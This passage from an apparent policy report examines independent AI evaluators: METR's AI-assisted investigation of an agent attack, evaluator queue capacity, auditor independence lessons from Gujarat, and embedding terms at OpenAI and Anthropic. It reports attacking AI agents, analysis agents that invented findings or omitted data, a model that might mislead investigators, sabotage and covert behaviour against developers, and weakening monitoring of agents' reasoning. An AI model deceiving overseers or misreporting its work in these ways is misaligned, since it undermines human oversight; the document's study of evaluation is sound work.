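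On the extra visits, the team corrected mistakes that would have appeared in a report written after the planned two days. On the first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team also thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, until it learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

METR disclosed several weaknesses in its analysis. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's use of stolen login details without making clear that the attacker had been deceptive. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly, and METR expects that errors remain. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on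 GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators, though it found no case of this.

To check some results by other means, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. This suggested that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. That is good evidence that the data were nearly complete, but it doesn't show that the AI agents interpreted the data correctly.

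Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, remarked that this was not exactly a complete study, and METR never claimed it was. The seven questions METR and OpenAI had agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would be enough. METR says a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time without AI help. Its findings about how many agents took part deserve more trust than its accounts of what particular agents were thinking, because they rest on counts the team could partly check.

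This investigation would be hard to repeat often. The $400,000 in credits was worth about 3% of METR's total contributions for 2024. An evaluator without free credits would have to find that money, and one with an ordinary capped connection could not have used the credits in six days. Nine OpenAI researchers also had to make time for detailed questions. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* compares the cost with a new Californian law that gives the state until January 2028 to certify outside verifiers. The state could certify a dozen organisations by then, but none of them might be able to afford such an investigation.

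### Why queues grow so quickly

Suppose four teams of evaluators share one waiting list, and the next free team takes the request that has waited longest. Requests arrive at random, and each assessment takes a team six weeks on average, though some take much longer than others. Queueing theorists call this the M/M/4 model. The two Ms stand for a standard kind of randomness in arrivals and durations, and the 4 is the number of teams. The four teams can complete about 35 assessments a year if they are never idle.

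Let *ρ* be the share of the time that the average team is busy. Let *C* be the chance that a new request finds all four teams busy. With *a* = 4*ρ*, the model gives

*C* = *B* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6 + *B*), where *B* = (*a*⁴/24) ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

average wait = *C* × 6 weeks ÷ (4 × (1 − *ρ*))

| Share of time busy | Assessments a year | Chance that all four teams are busy | Average wait before starting |
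|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 43% | 2 weeks |
| 90% | 31 | 79% | 12 weeks |
| 95% | 33 | 89% | 27 weeks |

Seven more assessments a year raise the average wait from two weeks to 12, and two more after that raise it to 27. The wait grows so fast because a team can't use a quiet fortnight to work on requests that haven't arrived yet, and when several arrive together, a team that is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up. The two-week wait depends on teams being idle 30% of the time, which a regulator might mistake for a sign that the scheme has too many evaluators.

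The model overstates waits in one respect, since they would be roughly half as long if every assessment took exactly six weeks. But it also assumes that any team can do any job, which understates them. If two of the teams test only hacking and two test only biology, with the work split evenly, the average wait at 90% use rises from 12 weeks to about 26. If each team serves only its own clients, it rises to 54 weeks. Real evaluators specialise, and confidentiality agreements and security checks make it hard to replace one with another at short notice.

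Waits grow longer when developers release models close together. Suppose the four teams receive only 12 requests in a year, which keeps them busy about 35% of the time. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is about a day. If all 12 arrive in the same week and each takes exactly six weeks, four start at once, four wait six weeks and four wait 12, for an average of six weeks. Developers have reason to release close together, since none wants a rival to have the better model for long.

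Public pressure can also concentrate evaluators' work into a short period. In October and November 2026, after the summer's incidents, METR placed six people inside Anthropic, published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring, and took on further assessments at OpenAI.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many teams the industry would need. Suppose eight developers each release four important models a year, and each model needs separate six-week assessments for hacking, biology and loss of control. Eleven teams with no idle time could barely complete the resulting 96 assessments a year, and keeping each team busy only 70% of the time would take about 16. If each team had six people, like Apollo's at OpenAI, that would be about 96 people, roughly twice METR's full-time staff. The scenario is invented, and three-person teams would halve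 the total. But a few years of training could produce that many people, so the shortage need not be permanent.

### What gives way

A developer that has announced a release date is unlikely to wait 12 weeks for an evaluator. If the developer keeps to that date, the evaluator has to do less testing.

An evaluator that is short of time usually tests in less depth. SecureBio, for example, had four business days with Astra, a fifth of the 20 that the evaluators' own standard recommends. In four days, an evaluator can run tests it has already built but has little time to adapt them to the new model or investigate odd results.

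Evaluators can also cover fewer companies. METR has examined Anthropic many more times than Google or Meta, and it can examine only companies that give it access. A reader who sees more reported problems at Anthropic may conclude that its models are worse, but there are more reports partly because evaluators have examined those models more.

Lack of time also makes evaluators less independent. An evaluator in a hurry will accept the developer's selection of transcripts, reuse its test results or comment on its risk report, because these are all quicker than starting from scratch. Much of METR's work in 2026 consisted of reviewing sections of Anthropic's own risk reports. Such reviews can be thorough, as the 11-week one was, but the developer has already chosen the questions and much of the evidence. Access terms add further delays. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's team must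 involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who aren't on an approved list.

### Two schemes that ran short of assessors

Other government schemes have made outside assessment compulsory before there were enough assessors. In the European Union, national authorities designate organisations called notified bodies to certify medical devices. In 2017, Regulation 2017/745 tightened the rules and required every notified body to apply for designation again and manufacturers to replace their existing certificates. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned, only about 20 bodies had their new designation.

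The European Commission proposed more time in January 2023, when there were 36 notified bodies. According to its proposal, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, but at that pace the notified bodies would have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. A new certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months.

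The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. About 50 notified bodies had been designated by 2025. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform that would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews.

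The American defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. It began on 10 November 2025, mostly with contractors assessing themselves. Under the rules, contracts would generally begin to require certificates from outside assessors on 10 November 2026, and the scheme would apply in full two years later. In 2024 the department estimated that 76,598 firms would eventually need an outside assessment, but in late 2025 only about 80 companies were authorised to carry them out.

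That is about 960 firms for each assessment company. Since certificates last three years, each company would have to complete about 320 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the number of assessment companies is growing and some have large staffs. The phases also allow time for growth that a single starting date would not.

In both schemes, the authority had to approve the assessors before the assessors could approve anyone else. European manufacturers couldn't get new certificates from bodies that were waiting for designation. The same could happen in AI if a law required outside assessment from a fixed date and the state took years to certify its first verifiers.

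The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Thousands of manufacturers and tens of thousands of contractors need assessors, but only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI scheme could work with about a hundred people if they had rare skills. CMMC's assessors check 110 written requirements, and an organisation can train people to do that. Frontier evaluators have no such list, and part of their job is to look for dangers nobody has written down yet.

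Extending a deadline also carries a different risk for AI models than for medical devices. When the EU extended old certificates, hospitals mostly kept using devices whose faults and benefits they already knew. A new AI model has no such record. If a regulator lets a developer release one without an assessment because every evaluator is busy, the public is exposed to its risks when the least is known about it.

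### Ways to shorten the queue

A regulator can phase in the duty, starting with the largest developers and the most dangerous abilities. It could tie each phase to the number of teams ready to work, which would avoid the European problem of deadlines that nobody could meet. But if the duty doesn't start until there are enough evaluators, developers have less reason to help train them. A latest start date would deal with that, and the regulator could require a booked assessment for any extension, as the EU did.

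Evaluators could also examine companies at regular intervals instead of testing every model just before release. METR argues in its progress report that this looks much more promising for the risk that a model works against its developer. It also spreads out the work, because the evaluator can schedule assessments independently of releases. With eight developers and four releases each, 32 six-week assessments a year would keep four teams busy 92% of the time. Assessing each company twice a year would take only 46% of their time. That gain would disappear if examining a whole company took 12 weeks instead of six, which is quite possible given how long the pilots have taken. A new model with a large jump in ability would still need its own test.

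Giving priority to the riskiest models shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for others. In the example with four teams at 90% use, suppose a fifth of requests go to the front of the queue without interrupting work already under way. Their average wait falls from 12 weeks to about 10 days, and everyone else's rises to about 14 weeks. This is worthwhile if the regulator can tell which models are risky before testing. It could use the amount of computing used in training and the developer's own early results, but a developer might then play down those results to avoid a longer examination, or exaggerate them to jump the queue.

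Evaluators can save time by reusing results instead of each running the same basic tests. Under an agreement announced in 2025, developers could test a model once with Scale AI, an American data company, and share the results with several governments' institutes, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. But a mistake in the shared results would reach every institute, so an institute might accept them for routine questions and spend its own time on different tests. Old results also need an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the developer has given the model new tools.

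Provisional approval lets a product go ahead before the work is finished. CMMC gives a contractor that meets at least 80% of the scored requirements, including certain essential ones, a conditional certificate for 180 days while it fixes the rest. An AI regulator could similarly allow a release to a limited group of customers, with strict monitoring, while an evaluator finished its tests. Such a release makes sense only if the developer can withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so open models would have to wait for the full assessment.

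The regulator could also provisionally approve new evaluators to work under supervision on one narrow subject. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities. A small biology group could then start work before it had learned to test other subjects.

Automation can shorten assessments, and small savings matter when teams are nearly always busy. At 31 assessments a year, cutting the average from six weeks to five would reduce the wait from 12 weeks to about two and a half. METR has released Hawk, its software for running many tests at once, and at least one government unit has used it. But the Hugging Face case suggests that AI agents save more time on reading than on judgement, because people still have to check what the agents report. Evaluators would also be wiser to do the analysis with a different company's model, or an open one on their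 own machines, than with a model that took part in the incident. An outside company's model would raise confidentiality problems, though, and an open one might be less capable.

Money helps most with computing and with keeping evaluators available between assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund could also pay for assessing a developer that no evaluator has examined yet. More funding won't produce experienced evaluators quickly, and if several well-funded organisations compete for the same few researchers, salaries may rise faster than the amount of testing. Some of the money would do more good if spent on training.

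Governments could keep a team in reserve. In the example, with 31 assessments a year, adding a fifth team would cut the average wait from 12 weeks to less than two. The five teams would then be idle 28% of the time on average, which a finance ministry may find hard to accept. Between emergencies, the reserve team could repeat other evaluators' work, write new tests and train recruits, as long as it could drop these tasks within a day or two. When METR and OpenAI agreed on terms, METR's investigators reached OpenAI that evening, which was possible only because METR had three suitable people free to go.

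## Do evaluators report what they find when developers pay them and grant access?

METR's investigators could start work on the Hugging Face attack so quickly because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI could have refused, or invited someone else. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may have reasons to describe a serious problem gently.

### How reports become milder without anyone lying

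Suppose an evaluator reads 200 transcripts and finds three in which a model appears to sabotage its task. The evaluator could report apparent sabotage in 1.5% of transcripts, or rare behaviour that deserves further study. Both statements are accurate, but an evaluator that wants the developer to hire it again has reason to prefer the vaguer one. It may also accept the developer's explanation of a borderline case, stop investigating a day early, or propose a narrower question at the outset.

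Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the British institute. But METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Six of its ten or so assessments in 2026 concerned only Anthropic, so METR could lose more than half of this work if it quarreled with that company.

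In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about AI auditors, quotes evaluators as saying "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The remark is second-hand, and she doesn't name the speakers. A rule about fees would not help an evaluator who fears losing access.

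Evaluators can also depend on developers through jobs and shares. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose former employees may own shares that they can't sell for years. Evaluators may also hope to work for a company they are examining. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of it. This rule deals with shares, but evaluators can't declare every job they might later want.

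A whole organisation can have the same problem. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz describes, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners weren't eager to sell. Still, an evaluator that a client might buy could lose far more than its next fee by displeasing that client.

When evaluators compete, a developer can also mislead the public even if every evaluator reports what it believes, because competent evaluators can disagree. Suppose the evidence about a dangerous model is hard to interpret, and each competent evaluator has a 20% chance of clearing it. If the developer can try three evaluators whose judgements are independent, and publish only a favourable report, the chance that the model is cleared rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five evaluators, it is about 67%.

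### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was less than it cost to take the readings.

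Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and used a random draw to put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
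- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not the date.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

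Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because a very low reading would attract more attention.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, from 29% to roughly 6%. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, instead describes audits as 80% more likely to look falsely favorable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. That greatly understates the effect, because false reports were nearly five times as common under the old rules.

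Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so it didn't come from attracting better auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

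Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient, despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. The accuracy payments appear to have helped further, but the evidence for that isn't experimental. The measurements also have gaps. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report, and the back-checks under the old rules disproportionately covered plants whose auditors also worked under the new ones.

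Both groups of plants were subject to the certification and rotation rules. So in Gujarat, neither the threat of losing a licence nor a three-year limit on working for one client kept auditors honest when plants chose and paid them.

### Ratings agencies and supplier factories

Credit rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to judge how safe they were. The policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency hesitated to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take the bundle to a more obliging competitor. Governments had recognised these agencies, much as a state would license AI evaluators.

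Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that looked for the effect in ratings data. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business. The gap between the teams' judgements helped predict later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study used random assignment, but a lack of skill would not explain either result well.

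Private auditors of supplier factories show the same pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Individual auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so the finding about payment is weaker evidence than the trial. The finding about repeat visits raises a concern about embedded evaluators, who may share an office with a developer's staff for months.

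### What AI could copy

Paying evaluators from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Random assignment is harder, because dozens of firms could audit a textile plant but perhaps two or three teams can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Choosing among those teams at random changes little if they all want to stay on good terms with every developer.

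Back-checks and accuracy pay are even harder to apply to AI evaluation. The colleges checked the auditors by measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. An AI evaluator may have to judge whether a training run taught a model to deceive its developer, which no instrument can measure. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests or reread a sample of the transcripts, but differences between their results might reflect how hard each team tried to elicit the model's abilities.

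There are also too few assessments to catch a lenient evaluator statistically. If evaluators published ten assessments a year, a supervisor who back-checked 20% of them would check only two. Even if 29% of reports were false, as in Gujarat, and back-checks caught every false report, the supervisor would find nothing wrong about half the time. A supervisor would do better to check parts of every assessment.

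The trial also provides less evidence about access. A plant in Gujarat that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it had a strong reason to admit any auditor. A frontier developer that turns an evaluator away usually risks only bad publicity. METR already has much of the financial independence that the Gujarat scheme gave auditors, but it still has to negotiate with each developer for access to its systems.

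### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Until then OpenAI had tightly controlled what evaluators published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of the post.

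METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, beginning in July, as a pilot for embedded work. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, and the computers they used never left the building, according to the broadcaster CNA. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own that it had done so.

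NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* recounts an early October Reuters report that, after the September pledges, both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. That fear is reasonable when one evaluator works inside several competitors, and some details that matter for judging a model's risks are also commercially valuable.

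Anthropic then softened its position and published its main terms. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

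These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after SecureBio finishes reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. That prospect could make SecureBio less critical, though it may have no effect on the review.

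Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR has a contract with Anthropic, whereas bank examiners have the backing of a regulator and the law.

OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November and gave each evaluator its own subject. Apollo will look for covert behaviour against the company and check whether OpenAI would notice it. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will produce analysis mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this last arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports his view.

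Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but has agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a training run rewarded a model for hiding mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some true statements become public.

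| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, others only with OpenAI's involvement |
| Publication | Broad summary only | Own findings, with no veto | Two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Evaluators can't disclose them independently | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain their effect |

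OpenAI's November terms are better than those of its summer pilot but fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's promise.

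Anthropic's deal with Accenture raises the older problem of payment. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt both companies. In that respect Accenture resembles Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts.

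None of this shows that AI evaluators have softened their findings. METR published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack and has reported weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But AI evaluations have had no equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat, so nobody can compare what evaluators published with what they should have published.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with good terms depends on the developer's employees being willing to talk to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

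Korbak wrote in a post that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies sharing any intellectual property.

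OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denies that OpenAI dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The company gave no specifics, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes, and declined to argue the case in public.

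Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to METR can still pass on something he shouldn't. Later events don't settle it either. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but six weeks later OpenAI chose METR as one of the four evaluators. However, the November terms let OpenAI decide which employees Apollo can talk to.

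Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Engineers who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing rules on what employees may tell evaluators. It could also ask someone outside management to review any decision to dismiss an employee over contact with an evaluator.

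### Should licensed evaluators compete for developers?

Some reformers would let developers choose from a market of licensed evaluators. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such a market in 2023, and Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes a similar one. The government would define the safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to verify them. A developer would hire one of these organisations, which could lose its licence if it failed to ensure those outcomes. In Fathom's version, developers that join would get partial protection from lawsuits.

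The idea is attractive because governments are slow and lack technical staff, while evaluators competing for business would have a reason to find better and cheaper ways to measure safety. Freedman also hopes independent verifiers would keep the facts separate from political decisions about how to act on them.

Scholl, who worked on the economics of AI at RAND, thinks the evaluators would compete on speed and cost instead, and do no more than the government's minimum. He argues that punishment comes too late and is too light to change this. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron, but governments have since been reluctant to destroy another large accounting firm. Unlike the buyer of a building, AI's customers might not demand strictness, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall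 on other people.

Gujarat's audit market under the old rules resembled the one Scholl fears. Certified auditors competed for clients by lowering the quality of their audits, and the average price fell to 24,000 rupees, when an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. But Gujarat's regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them, so the case is evidence against an unsupervised market. It doesn't show what would happen if a regulator checked the work and withdrew licences.

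Customers also may not punish an evaluator's mistakes by leaving, because there are so few others to hire. Irregular says it lost no clients after the break-ins, perhaps because the clients shared the blame and had few alternatives.

Despite these objections, part of Hadfield and Clark's proposal still holds. Approved tests can go out of date within months, so the government has good reason to define the outcome and let evaluators choose the method. It can do this without letting developers choose their evaluator.

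Scholl overstates the problem, though, when he writes that assigning evaluators at random would destroy the incentive to innovate. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, auditors could not choose their plants, but the pool paid the most accurate auditors 50% more per audit than the least accurate, so they still had a reason to do better work. An AI scheme could give more work to evaluators whose findings prove accurate, once there is a fair way to measure accuracy.

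### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. Four companies contributing $50 million each would provide $200 million, almost three times what METR raised from donors in six months of 2026. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also supports pooled funding, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

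A fund stops a developer from using fees to reward or punish an evaluator, but a voluntary fund still depends on the developers as a group. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being evaluated, provide the initial money and that an independent non-profit run the fund. A company that disliked an evaluator's reports could still stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

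Having a third party assign evaluators would also stop developers from trying several until one is favourable. A regulator could shortlist teams with the right skills and let the developer object to any with a real conflict of interest. Assignment makes no difference where only one team is qualified. It also fails if the developer can limit an unwelcome evaluator to, say, four days of access over a slow connection, so the regulator would have to set minimum access too.

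Rotation would limit the familiarity that Short and colleagues found in factory audits. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators who work with a single company after a set period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation does little alone, as the rule in Gujarat shows, because the next auditor also wants the plant's business. In AI, it could do harm by replacing people who have spent months learning a developer's systems with people who have never seen them. Rotating a few individuals at a time within an evaluator would lose less knowledge.

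Hiring several evaluators helps if their subjects overlap. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study separate subjects, so if Apollo is too lenient about covert behaviour, Transluce's report on OpenAI's alignment tests may never reveal it. If two evaluators studied the same question and had the right to publish separately, each would know that the other could expose a lenient assessment. In the earlier example, a developer that had to publish all three reports would gain nothing from finding one evaluator that cleared its model.

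Publication rights cost little and need no new institution, but they can leave gaps in what is reported even when a developer has no veto. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication without asking for their approval. But the companies could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through. An evaluator could make withdrawals easier to spot by announcing each assessment when it begins, so that readers notice if no report appears.

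More than 100 researchers and practitioners combined several of these remedies in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The letter asks for five things:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own them, have no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
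2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board and publish their findings, subject only to limited, temporary redactions.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after publishing them.
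5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to meeting these conditions. Apollo's approved list of OpenAI employees is hard to reconcile with candid conversation, and SecureBio's need for permission to publish conflicts with editorial control. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement that bars it from publishing results on models OpenAI keeps internal.

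Transluce probably judged that limited access was better than none, and it may have been right. But if one evaluator refuses poor terms, the developer can offer them to another, and the first loses its access without improving the terms. Developers will have to meet the minimum conditions only if every capable evaluator insists on them or a law requires them.

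## What must an evaluator show to be approved, and who decides?

A law that guarantees access for evaluators must also define who qualifies as one. Otherwise a developer could comply by hiring a firm that knows nothing about AI. By December 2026 California had passed two laws on approving evaluators, and Congress had a bill to license them. The two laws and the bill are fairly detailed about independence and paperwork, but they leave officials to decide later what makes a safety test good enough.

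### The usual chain

Suppose a town wants to know how much lead is in its drinking water. A laboratory tests the water using a method published by a standards body. A separate organisation, the accreditor, has already inspected the laboratory's staff, equipment and records, and checked how accurately it measures samples with a known lead content. If the town trusts the accreditor, it can rely on the result without understanding chemistry.

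Much of this work follows standards that two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish together. Four of them bear on AI evaluators:

- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditors, and allows them no more than two years between assessments of the organisations they accredit.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories, which have to show that their methods work and estimate how uncertain their results are.
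- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 42006 governs bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

The laboratory standard is the closest match for an organisation that tests models. It would be hard to meet, because few AI evaluators can say how far their results would differ from another team's. Accreditation also covers only a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead can't claim accreditation for its bacteria tests. An AI accreditor could similarly approve one evaluator for hacking tests and another for biology tests.

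ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of the four written for AI, and it covers audits of a company's AI management system, not tests of its models. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk reviews and records a company uses to run its AI work. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what such a system should contain. An auditor checks that the company has one and follows it, and can do so without running a model.

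A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate while its newest model was able to break into a hospital's network. The certificate would still be useful, since a procedure requiring someone to check the internet connection before each hacking test might have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests. But an auditor who can confirm that a company has such a procedure may not know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A regulator that accepted management-system auditors as model testers would quickly fill its register with people unsuited to the work.

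### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the state's independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

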